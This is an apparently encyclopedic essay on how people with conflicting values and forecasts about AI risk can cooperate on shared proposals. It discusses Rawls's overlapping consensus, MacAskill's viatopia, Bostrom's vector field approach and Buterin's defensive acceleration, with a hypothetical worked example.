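# Finding overlapping values among people who disagree, as a basis for cooperation on AI risk

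## The idea and the disagreements it is meant for

Finding overlapping values is a way for people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) to work together while they still disagree about what a good long-term future is and how to reach it. Each member of a group lists the actions, rules and goals they could accept. The group acts together on whatever appears on every list and leaves the rest open. Nobody has to give up a view or show that the others are wrong first.

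What counts as acceptable needs a definition, because hardly anyone in a group gets their first choice. A member's *fallback* is what that member expects to happen if the group reaches no agreement. The member's *acceptable set* holds every option that he or she prefers to the fallback. So an option can be acceptable to everyone and the favourite of no one; it only has to beat having no agreement. For n members with acceptable sets A₁, A₂, ..., Aₙ, the *overlap* is the intersection

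A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ ... ∩ Aₙ,

which is to say the options that belong to all the sets at once. A single refusal keeps an option out.

The definition does not depend on members' reasons, so two members can accept the same rule, each for reasons the other rejects. John Rawls's "overlapping consensus" in political philosophy and Cass Sunstein's "incompletely theorized agreement" in legal theory rely on the same possibility. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) come close to the principle in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, where they ask researchers of every camp to offer one another terms of cooperation that all of them can reasonably endorse.

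### The risks, and who disagrees about them

"AI risk" covers several different fears. One is misuse, such as running scams with AI, looking for security holes in other people's software, or getting help with a biological weapon. Another is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a situation where nobody controls an AI system any longer and there is no clear way to regain control. This fear is behind much of the talk of *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Some people fear most that a company, a government or a handful of individuals will use AI to gain so much power that nobody else can check them. Some harm is already happening, such as biased automated decisions about who gets a job or a loan.

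The kinds of evidence behind these fears differ greatly. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on AI-generated media and on cybersecurity robust, while the case for risks from future capabilities rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Their evidence stops before December 2025. They chose to focus the 2026 edition of their report on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition covered.

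Researchers have disagreed publicly for some time about which AI risks deserve attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Bristow and colleagues recount that other researchers working on the dangers of AI attacked the letter because they thought it dwelt on speculative risks and passed over the harm the industry was already doing. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls this complaint the "distraction argument". The argument is that talent, money and attention are limited, so whatever goes to unlikely catastrophes can't be used to help people AI is hurting now.

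The two sides are usually called "AI safety" (or "alignment") and "AI ethics". Safety researchers tend to think that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous systems that nobody can control. Ethics researchers tend to think this is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, and they attribute AI's harms more to society than to the technology.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, measured how much AI ethics and AI safety research engage with each other. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety, and had a language model score each paper on how far it engages with the other field and how far it brings the two together. By that measure, 95.4% of the papers are disengaged. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field. The scoring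 is rough, because when the two researchers rated 272 of the papers themselves, they agreed with the model only moderately until they had read its reasons and changed some of their own ratings. But the share is so high that most papers would still count as disengaged even with a good deal of scoring error.

The same survey found many shared concerns, such as systems that nobody can explain, results that nobody can reproduce, and weak governance. Only 59 papers do what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "critical bridging", which here means working together on such problems without hiding the disagreements. So there is probably more overlap between these fields than researchers are using.

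There are more than two camps. Bristow and colleagues call the binary a caricature and list many other groups, including open-source developers, security professionals, regulators and accelerationists ("e/acc"), who want AI to advance faster. People who focus on the long-term future also disagree with each other. A *longtermist* holds that improving the long-term future is a leading moral priority, and may fear extinction most because it would cut off a vast and good future. Others give priority to preventing *s-risks*, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything so far, and think a future with a huge number of minds could itself be the danger.

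### Ends, beliefs and policies

Some of these disputes concern *ends*, or what is good, such as how much the far future counts and whether preventing misery matters more than creating happiness. Others concern *beliefs* about what AI will do, such as how soon it will outperform people and whether its makers can control it. Still others concern *policies*, or what to do about AI. Two people can agree on any one of these and disagree on the others.

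Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. Yet Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99% and LeCun puts it at effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). In *Why They Disagree*, a paper they have since revised, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) trace the gap to differing views on whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved systems can repair the damage if one system fails badly.

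Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both believe that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about some other matters of fact, including whether the gains will spread without help from government. They also differ in their values. Altman thinks the transition is good on balance, while Dalio holds that a change that benefits people on average can still be an emergency for those it harms. Better forecasts would not settle this difference in values.

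People can support the same AI policies even when their forecasts or values differ. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and others, describes AI transforming the world within a few years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect gradual change like that brought by electricity and the internet. In November 2025, writers from both sides published a joint text in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which supports transparency about safety measures, independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. On values, Bristow and colleagues describe the alignment camp as mainly utilitarian (protecting the interests of the greatest number, including future generations) and the ethics camp as egalitarian or focused on the worst off, but find that both camps support many of the same proposals.

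Koçak and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the disagreement over AI is about values. They had several language models break down guests' remarks on AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, into conclusions and the premises supporting them. They then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, over 9,000 pairs in all, and looked for the premises on which the two sides disagreed. They called a disagreement a "root" if it did not depend on another disagreement in the same pair. Claims about cause and effect made up 40.1% of the roots, forecasts 25.7%, and values only 11.1%. In the debate about jobs, the share for values was 6.7%. In the debate over AI companions, values accounted for about a third of the disagreements, but that debate was small and the researchers could not rule out chance as the explanation for the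 higher share.

One worry is that podcast guests seldom say what they value. The models also inferred unspoken premises, which made up 42.5% of the value premises they found. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and had no reservations about 196. Koçak and colleagues add that opposing experts who argued with one another for months in an adversarial collaboration also turned out to differ mainly over forecasts and causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one such collaboration, with 22 participants.

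A second worry, which is harder to answer, is that the study compares people who expect a catastrophe with people who do not, and practically everyone in both groups thinks extinction would be bad. Someone who wants humanity to fill the galaxy and someone who fears the suffering this would bring might agree on every forecast and still want opposite things. A comparison of optimists with pessimists would hardly detect that disagreement. The 11.1% is therefore decent evidence about the public argument over whether AI is dangerous, but poor evidence about disagreements over the long-term future.

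It still helps to know whether a disagreement is about beliefs or ends. Research can, in principle, narrow a disagreement about beliefs, whereas people who disagree about ends are left to bargain or let the matter rest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the field to develop a shared vocabulary that distinguishes the two, so that attempts to bridge disagreements do not produce a false consensus. But to find an overlap, it is enough that people support the same policies.

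### Four people and six proposals

The following case is hypothetical. Ana wants humanity to flourish and spread. Ben wants above all to prevent extreme suffering. Chloe works on the harms AI does now, and Dev wants AI's benefits soon. They consider six proposals.

| Proposal | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | In the overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident reporting | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | yes |
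| 2. Whistleblower protection | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | yes |
| 3. Outside audits | accepts | accepts | accepts | refuses | no |
| 4. A halt on superintelligence | accepts | accepts | refuses | refuses | no |
| 5. Faster release of medical AI | accepts | refuses | accepts | accepts | no |
| 6. Rapid space settlement | accepts | refuses | refuses | accepts | no |

Ana's acceptable set is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, Ben's is {1, 2, 3, 4}, Chloe's is {1, 2, 3, 5} and Dev's is {1, 2, 5, 6}. Only 1 and 2 are in all four sets.

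Incident reporting requires developers to tell an authority when their systems cause harm or nearly do. Ana and Ben support it because small failures may be early signs of large ones, though they worry about different large failures. Chloe wants a record of who gets hurt. Dev thinks a scandal that comes out late would set the technology back further than a report would, and he supports whistleblowers for the same reason.

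The refusals are just as mixed. Dev's and Chloe's rest on beliefs. Dev rejects audits because he believes they would delay releases for months, and he might relent if somebody showed him a quick one. Chloe rejects the halt on superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans) because she does not expect anyone to build it and thinks a campaign against it would use up political attention. Ben rejects space settlement because of his ends. Even if he grants that the rockets will work and the colonies will thrive, he will still object that more minds in more places means more room for suffering.

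Ben and Dev determine the overlap, because proposals 1 and 2 are the only ones they both accept. Ana accepts every proposal, so she never narrows the overlap. If Dev left the group, the overlap would also include audits, and if Ben left, it would also include faster medical AI. If Ana or Chloe left, it would stay the same.

Other ways of handling the same disagreement would give different results. Persuasion would mean trying to change what somebody believes or values, for instance by convincing Dev that audits are quick, whereas the search for an overlap works with the views all four people already hold. A majority vote would approve audits over Dev's objection and faster medical AI over Ben's, each by three to one. In a moral trade, Dev might agree to put up with audits if Ben put up with faster medical AI, while the overlap contains only what each of the four would accept with nothing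 in exchange.

Members can still pursue goals outside the overlap, alone or in smaller groups. Ana and Ben can work with Dev on incident reporting all week and campaign for the halt on Saturday. Real people have done something similar. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Kokotajlo and Larsen were two of the proposal's six authors. The text they had signed with Narayanan and Kapoor eight months earlier did not include such a delay or rule one out.

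## Why cooperate before agreeing on the long-term path

Kokotajlo, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor signed a joint text without settling their main dispute. The argument for doing this deliberately is that people will probably keep disagreeing about what a good long-term future is, some decisions about AI will come up before they agree, and some possible next steps look good on many of their views. If so, a group that insists on agreeing on long-term goals first will miss decisions it could have influenced.

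Any of the three claims could be false. If enough thinking would bring everyone to the same values, it might be wiser to think first and act together later. If nothing important will happen for a century, there is time to think first. If every next step helps people who hold one view at the expense of people who hold another, they have nothing to cooperate on.

### Would people agree if they thought for longer?

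In 2025, Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of very advanced AI, published *Convergence and Compromise*. In it, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse ask whether to expect widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, or "WAM-convergence". Most people with power would have to arrive at the same moral view, the view would have to be right, and they would have to want to act on it.

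The motivation condition for WAM-convergence requires people who would change course if they learned they were wrong. Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes this is the best thing to do, but would carry on even if she learned that something else was better. She doesn't meet the condition, because she cares about one particular good thing.

People with very different outlooks all want health, wealth and the freedom to run their own lives, and many moral quarrels turn out to be about facts, which gives some reason for hope. Koçak and colleagues' finding that values made up only a ninth of the root disagreements about existential risk is consistent with this. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people agree on health and wealth because these help with almost any aim, and that once technology can supply them in full, people will turn to the aims themselves. For example, someone who thinks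 pleasure makes a life good and someone who thinks getting what you want makes it good can both support curing disease. But with enough control over minds, the first might want something like uninterrupted bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would consider a poor life.

They also think people agree today partly because they have reflected so little. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, whichever way they went. After a hundred miles, even a small difference in direction will have put them far apart. This comparison assumes that reflection is at least partly aimless. If there is something for careful thinkers to find, more reflection could bring them closer together, so the comparison illustrates the worry that people will diverge but gives little reason to believe it.

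Their point about conformity has more evidence behind it. Under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced in 1890 that God wanted an end to polygamy, and today most Mormons disapprove of it. People can come to share a view because they faced pressure not to hold another one.

Moral progress is another reason for hope, but its causes may not persist. Over the last few centuries, many countries abolished slavery and adopted democracy, and the World Values Survey finds that values shift in a similar direction as countries grow richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the wave of liberal values may instead have depended on who industrialised first and who won the big wars. Or liberal societies may have done better economically, an advantage that could vanish once human labour has no economic value. They also observe that the victims of past wrongs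 drove much of the progress by protesting and striking. The some 200 million chickens that humans slaughter each day can't do this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

Advanced AI may not change this, even if it could correct people's factual mistakes and reason about ethics better than any human, because people would still decide what to ask it. Politicians today pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, but seldom ask whether it is wrong. AI could also make people so rich that they run out of things to buy for themselves, but they might not spend the rest on doing good. MacAskill and Moorhouse look at today's billionaires, whose $16 trillion would bring in about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. These billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

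The essay's main argument is a dilemma about what morality is. If there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the correct view to strike most people as strange, even alien. If believing a moral claim is enough to make a person want to act on it, people who would dislike the result have a reason not to learn the truth. If believing it is not enough, they can accept the truth and carry on as before, as many people do with giving to charity.

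If there are no such truths, each person's standard is their own values, perhaps as they would be after ideal reflection, and it is hard to see why everyone's reflection would lead to the same values. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, who want as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, could disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of brain or computer should have them. People would also reflect in different ways, with some trusting their first intuitions and others giving them up for a simpler theory.

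This is a good argument against complete convergence. How much it matters depends on an assumption from an earlier essay in the series, that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible. On that assumption, two people who almost agree may still regard each other's ideal future as a huge loss. Someone who thinks many futures would be nearly as good as the best can accept every step of the argument and still expect people to agree closely enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse still see some hope, because they think a minority with the right values might do well by trading with everyone else.

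There is little evidence on the other side. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) takes the hopeful view that people from different cultures can reach similar ethical conclusions if they have the same evidence and ways of reasoning. That condition is hard to meet, because people also dispute which ways of reasoning to use.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes a more concrete case. In a method called Moral Graph Elicitation, a language model interviews people about hard decisions and asks them to reflect on what they would pay attention to. One question was how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first preferred an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they paid attention to whether she could consult mentors she trusts and how the choice relates to her own faith and conscience. A supporter of abortion rights could want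 the same things for her. The participants had moved towards an answer that others could accept, but there is no sign that they changed their minds about abortion. This is some evidence that reflection can enlarge the overlap between people's values, but much weaker evidence that it makes their ends the same.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a chatbot changed how wrong people judged certain acts to be. The same people became more lenient about some acts and stricter about others, depending on which way the chatbot pushed them, and the changes lasted at least two weeks. If everyone reflected with the help of AI systems and ended up agreeing, the companies that trained those systems might have caused the agreement.

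### Living together as the question

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue against waiting for people's values to converge. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they speak only for themselves. They argue that much thinking about AI safety relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that rational people with enough time, information and freedom would end up with the same beliefs and values. One of their examples is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 plan, "coherent extrapolated volition", in which AI would aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together".

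Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom of convergence to Euclid's rule about parallel lines. Geometry can be consistent with the rule or with a replacement, but only a geometry that replaces it fits the surface of a globe. They think AI safety can also do without convergence, and that a theory without it fits actual societies better. They would ask the older question "How can we live together?" instead of asking how to align AI with human values.

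Leibo and colleagues argue that people who disagree can cooperate by relying on conventions and institutions. Drivers going to different places follow the same traffic rules, and the loser of a lawsuit may accept the ruling because the procedure was fair. For AI, they want each community to have a say in how the systems it uses behave. They also want many parties, from individual users to regulators, to share authority over AI so that no single group can dominate the rest.

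Leibo and colleagues point out that some disagreements survive education, better information and plenty of time to think. That is good evidence about politics in practice. It can't refute the axiom, which is about ideal conditions that nobody has observed, but they claim only that the axiom is optional and doubtful. They are less convincing when they extend the doubt to facts. They hold that even what counts as good evidence depends on culture, yet they accept that better information can settle some disputes, as it must if anyone is to find out whether an AI system is dangerous.

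They count coercion among the things that hold a society together, and give the example of the US government enforcing desegregation on people who opposed it. This differs from an overlap of values, because someone who obeys a rule only under threat of force has not accepted it in the way an overlap requires. Their reliance on trial and error is also a problem. Courts and legislatures improved because people lived through the mistakes and corrected them, which would be impossible after human extinction.

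The case for early cooperation assumes only that people will still disagree about ultimate goals when the next few decisions about AI are made. Even someone who believes that a million years of reflection would unite humanity can accept this, because those decisions will come much sooner. Whether people would eventually agree matters more for long-term plans that depend on such agreement.

### Decisions that will not wait

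*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) describes how developers racing to build superintelligence could each spend less on safety research and become less willing to accept delays for testing, because each wants to be first. The race would go on whether or not people who worry about AI had agreed on anything, so it is what happens by default while a group is still debating its goals. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas also appeal to urgency in their case for a united AI policy community.

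People could try to make time for agreement by pausing AI development. In a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, MacAskill supported slowing down once AI systems do AI research themselves. He opposed halting new training runs now because companies that are behind, some of them less careful, would catch up with the leaders, and everyone could keep stockpiling chips. If anyone then broke the pause, he argued, progress could be faster than before. Wiblin answered that governments should at least prepare to stop quickly if alarming evidence turns up, and MacAskill agreed.

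MacAskill may be wrong about the effects of a pause, but a pause would still require cooperation, because people with different goals would have to agree to it and keep to it.

Other decisions can wait. MacAskill suggested a rule against settling other star systems before 2100, because later spacecraft may never overtake the first ones, and whoever sent those could end up with the resources. He calls such a rule "lock-out", meaning that it fixes in place a process that stays open-ended. So the urgency applies to how companies build AI and who controls it, but not to what humanity should eventually do with the galaxy, where disagreement about ends is probably deepest.

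### Next steps that are good on many views

John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill looks for the equivalent for a whole society. His provisional list contains material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

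Leibo and colleagues doubt that even preventing human extinction is common ground. Anyone who tries to prevent it has to decide which sacrifices are acceptable now, which parts of human life must survive, and whose idea of a flourishing future to use. Many cultures put sacred values above survival. Everyone also benefits from a lower risk whether or not they helped to reduce it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others.

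They are right about slogans, but people can also look for overlap among specific proposals, where the burdens are already spelled out. The hypothetical Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev can accept incident reporting without deciding which parts of human life matter most. The temptation to leave the work to others is also a problem, but people with identical ends face it too, so it is no reason to settle ends first.

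A proposal like incident reporting helps for the next year or two, but it doesn't settle whether to speed AI up or slow it down, or what to aim for over decades. People have made several attempts to set a longer-term direction that doesn't depend on agreeing where it leads.

### The long reflection and viatopia

MacAskill and fellow philosopher Toby Ord have promoted the idea of a *long reflection*. Humanity would first reach a stable state in which it is safe from catastrophe. It would then debate what a good life is and what the most flourishing society would look like, and only afterwards commit to a long-term path.

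In a long reflection, people would put off irreversible decisions until they had settled them through debate. Some people would lose a great deal by waiting. Bostrom and colleagues note that superintelligence might soon lead to technology that frees people from ageing. Someone who badly wants to live to see it, or wants their parents to, has reason to refuse a reflection that delays it. MacAskill now thinks the reflection may not need to last long. If AI systems did much of the thinking, a great deal of it could fit into a short time.

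MacAskill has since generalised the long reflection into what he calls *viatopia*, a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. In an earlier interview, he told 80,000 Hours that, although he is a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. With viatopia, he hopes to say something useful without knowing this, just as a teenager who has no idea what to do in life can still tell that a good education will help.

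MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other attitudes. Utopians aim for a particular ideal society, and later generations tend to find their ideals horrifying. "Protopians", the writer Kevin Kelly's term, solve the most urgent problem and then move on to the next. MacAskill thinks this won't be enough when many huge problems arrive at once. The protopian approach also gives no basis for deciding whether to speed up AI to advance medicine or slow it down for safety.

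There is an exact definition in a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. Give such an outcome a value of 100. A society with a 60% chance of reaching it and a 40% chance of an outcome worth nothing has an expected value of

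0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60,

so it qualifies. Now suppose the bad outcome contains a lot of suffering. Ana might still put it at 0, while Ben puts it at −50. By his reckoning, the same society has an expected value of

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−50) = 40,

and it fails. Ana and Ben agree about every probability here and still disagree about whether the society is a viatopia. So people can adopt the definition without sharing ends, but they may need to share some ends to apply it.

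MacAskill lists conditions that might help, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and arranging debate so that better arguments win over time. He left the details to later essays in the series. A month after the first essay, he proposed the ban on settling other stars, one of the few definite rules he has suggested. In Wiblin's summary of that interview, the model is the convention that wrote the US Constitution, which settled how decisions would be made but not what they would be. MacAskill also mentions Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", where communities pursue different ideals, anyone may leave, and nobody may impose an ideal on others.

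On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* suggested that markets could achieve most of what is needed if governments prevented a monopoly on superintelligence and taxed harm to third parties. Another replied that even a perfect market guarantees only that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which is compatible with one person living splendidly and eight billion living in misery. The first commenter agreed that redistribution would also be needed.

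The same commenter asked when viatopians and protopians would recommend different actions, since both want abundance and low risk. The rule about space is a plausible example. Interstellar settlement isn't hurting anyone today, so a protopian, who deals with urgent problems one at a time, would have no reason to restrict it yet.

People who are already certain which long-term future is best, whether for religious or philosophical reasons, have little reason to keep others open. Ben might refuse because one of those futures is the one he fears most. Others may worry about a dull compromise. On the same forum, peterbarnett warned in *peterbarnett's shortform* that a universal middle ground could disappoint every group by producing a universe that is weird and unfamiliar but not especially good for anyone's flourishing.

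### Who decides which arguments are better?

The main objection to viatopia is that it requires better arguments to win, but people disagree about which arguments are better. Leibo and colleagues list some of what different communities accept as justification: experiments, logical proof, sacred texts, the wisdom of elders, and agreement reached by talking. A society that wants to deliberate well has to choose among these or combine them somehow, so the dispute about ends becomes a dispute about method. Settling it would require an account of good reasoning that convinces nearly everyone, including people who currently reason in other ways, and nobody has one. People also often take up moral views to gain status, and few will admit it. One reader of the Forethought newsletter objected that if "we" were able to have a productive discussion about where to go, we would have had it already.

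MacAskill can hardly dismiss this, because he and Moorhouse use the same point against convergence. But his work contains a partial reply. He told Wiblin that any single actor probably has the wrong moral view, even after reflecting, and that a person with supreme power is less likely to reflect well. Wiblin added that such people no longer have equals who challenge their ideas and sharpen them. If that is right, spreading power widely should improve deliberation even when nobody can say what perfect deliberation would be. In a world like Nozick's, different communities could also deliberate in different ways and live with the results.

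People would then no longer need a shared method, only a shared rule against imposing their own on others. But that is still a lot to ask, because if one community creates digital minds and treats them in a way its neighbours regard as torture, the neighbours will not accept that it has a right to be left alone.

A different reply is that the objection treats two kinds of doubt as one. Sometimes a question has an answer that people don't know. Other times a person is torn between ways of reasoning that can't be combined, none of which is mistaken. In the second case there is no correct method to discover, and people may simply choose. That could be a relief for an individual, but a society still has to make decisions by some procedure, and people who chose differently will want different procedures.

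So viatopia has a stronger case as a way to avoid early, permanent mistakes than as a way to find the best future. People can agree to put off a decision without agreeing on how they will eventually make it.

### The vector field approach

Bostrom and colleagues try to avoid choosing among moral and political views altogether. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change what each view recommends. Suppose you now think that governments should put an amount of emphasis X on some aim, such as economic equality. In special circumstances Y, such as the approach of superintelligence, you should put an amount

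f_Y(X)

on it instead. People can start with very different values of X. If the function f is simple, for instance if it adds the same amount for everyone, they should all move in the same direction. Bostrom and colleagues compare the result to a vector field, which is a map with an arrow at every point.

They acknowledge a limit to the method. If superintelligence changed each ideology's advice in a different way, f would be just a lookup table, with a separate entry for each view and no general lesson. They also leave out changes that nobody would welcome. For example, superintelligence might give country A a stronger reason to attack country B, and B a stronger reason to attack A. "Attack each other more" would then be a shared direction, but no one wants it as a general policy.

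Their directions fall under four headings: efficiency, allocation, population and process. Under efficiency, they recommend more effort on AI safety, better ways to prevent failures of global coordination, and care not to waste what the technology makes possible.

Even when everyone's arrow points the same way, people may disagree about what to do, because each arrow starts from what that person would otherwise prefer, which may differ from current policy. Suppose Dev thinks society should normally spend 2 units on research into controlling AI and Ana thinks 6. The prospect of superintelligence adds 2 for each of them, so Dev now wants 4 and Ana wants 8. If society currently spends 1, both would accept raising it to 4. If it currently spends 5, Dev wants a cut and Ana wants an increase, so they would not both accept any change, even though their views shifted in the same direction by the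 same amount. The method should therefore work best where current efforts fall short of what almost anyone would want.

It depends on people agreeing that superintelligence is a serious prospect and that this strengthens the case for certain things. Chloe does not expect superintelligence, so the arrows give her no reason to change her position. Bostrom and colleagues accept this and say that a reader like her can treat their analysis as an intellectual exercise. Ben would object to one of the arrows, because Bostrom and colleagues want life from Earth to reach its full potential eventually, which includes settling space with self-replicating spacecraft. That is close to what Ben fears. Anyone who fears concentrated power will be alarmed by their suggestion that it might be better to favour a path that gives some actor a decisive advantage over all others. That actor could then stabilise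 the world and prevent a catastrophic failure of coordination.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, starts from the opposite fear. In his essay *My techno-optimism*, published in late 2023, he objects that too many plans to save the world involve giving a small group extreme power and hoping they will use it wisely. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, quotes Buterin's alternative, "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for defence, decentralisation, democracy or "differential". Buterin wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, preferably without relying on a powerful centre. He argues, with Switzerland as his main example, that where defence is easy, fewer people die in conflicts and free forms of government do better.

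In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained his position with three versions of an internet meme. In the first, which represents simple optimism, a bear is chasing a boy along a road to a bright castle, so the boy should hurry. In the second, the bright castle is beside or behind him and a dark one lies ahead, so he should stop. In Buterin's own version, the bear is behind him and the road ahead forks towards both castles, so he has to keep moving and also choose which way to go.

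Wiblin, the interviewer, said that people who want faster AI development and people who want it slower both praised the essay. He believed it might be the only thing that both the investor Marc Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had ever shared approvingly. Buterin thought this was because he takes two dangers equally seriously. One is that AI will kill everyone, and he put the chance of a terrible outcome at around 8% or 9%. The other is that attempts to prevent this will create a totalitarian world government, which is what many others fear most.

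Sharing an essay requires no sacrifice, so the praise doesn't show that either side would give anything up. But some people did act on the idea. Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, opened a programme for companies that build defensive technology. It offered founders a stipend for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000.

To support d/acc, a person has to agree that some technologies favour defence, that we can identify them, and that they should be actively promoted. Anyone who trusts the market to choose technologies will reject the last claim, since Buterin says that maximising profit won't lead to the right ones. Those who want a halt on superintelligence may like the vaccines and secure software but find them beside the point. MacAskill says many people who worry about existential risk think that only one strong authority could get the world through the danger, and anyone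 who thinks this will object to spreading power out.

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if all competing AI projects grow at a steady exponential rate, the balance of power among them will stay the same. If one of them makes a sudden leap, it could use its lead to find every further improvement first and then take over. Defensive technology that works among rough equals might be useless against that project.

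Buterin has also seen how hard it is for a decentralised group to deal with harm. He advised a scheme for funding public projects, and some of the money went to social media influencers many people disliked. He proposed letting participants pay $1 to reduce the amount a project received. In a passage Nielsen quotes, he says "lots of people hated it". If this is typical, a mixed group will find it easier to agree on something to build than on something to forbid. Nielsen is more hopeful about forbidding things, and points out that people have given up asbestos and CFCs even though they were profitable. He thinks the weakness is funding, because safety is often a public good that markets undersupply, and Buterin does not say what should change so that somebody pays for it.

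## Agreeing on an action for different reasons

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is probably the best-known list that people with opposed philosophies have agreed on. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 1948. Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher who took part in a UNESCO inquiry into the basis of human rights, recalled a meeting where someone expressed amazement that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on the same rights. The supporters replied that they agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

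Maritain believed that his own justification for human rights was the only true one, and he expected the others to believe the same of theirs. People still support human rights on very different grounds. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) mentions some who hold human life sacred, some who see rights as part of a contract between state and citizen, and some who see them as a tested way of promoting welfare and limiting harm.

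Forty-eight countries voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and none voted against it, but eight abstained, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. A vote like this shows what governments will accept at the time, but not which of them would still accept its list of rights if they became powerful enough to ignore it.

### Overlapping consensus and modus vivendi

The American political philosopher John Rawls asked how a democracy can stay united for generations when its citizens will never agree about religion or the purpose of life. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he answered that citizens can support the same conception of justice for different reasons, based on their own religious, philosophical or moral beliefs. He developed the idea further in *Political Liberalism* (1993).

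His model case contains three views. The first is a religion that supports toleration because it teaches that faith must be free. The second is a moral philosophy centred on individual freedom, like that of Kant or John Stuart Mill. People who hold the third view have no complete philosophy, but think that the values of a fair political system normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. All three lead to the same principles, much as mathematicians can prove one theorem from different premises.

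Citizens in an overlapping consensus accept a set of basic rights and liberties, give these priority over other goals, and make sure that everyone has the means to use them. Rawls says an agreement on justice is worthless unless citizens also share rules for weighing evidence in public debate. He limits these rules to common sense and uncontroversial science. Citizens leave open what makes a life good, and each decides privately whether the shared conception of justice is true.

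By Rawls's standard, two people have hardly agreed on anything if they sign a rule that developers must stop training any AI system that proves dangerous, but then argue for years over whether a particular test result shows that a system is dangerous.

He contrasts an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a settlement that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. His standard example is a treaty between two hostile states. They write the terms so that neither gains by breaking them, and both remain ready to pursue their own aims at the other's expense if conditions change. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants could tolerate each other only in this way. Both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so whichever side became dominant would have stopped tolerating the other.

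Rawls distinguishes the two by asking whether people would keep supporting the arrangement if their own side became dominant. This matters for any group looking for an overlap, because a member's fallback usually improves as their side gains power, leaving fewer options that beat it. Suppose Dev, who had refused outside audits, expects his opponents to pass a harsh licensing law if he holds out. He rates audits at 3 and the law at 1, so he accepts audits. Then his allies win an election and can block all regulation, an outcome he rates at 5. Audits are now worse than his fallback, so he withdraws his support, even though he still rates them at 3.

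If Dev believed that companies owe the public an independent check, he would support audits even when he could block them. He would list "audits" with or without that belief, so the overlap looks the same. The others could ask him what he would do if his side won, though he might not know.

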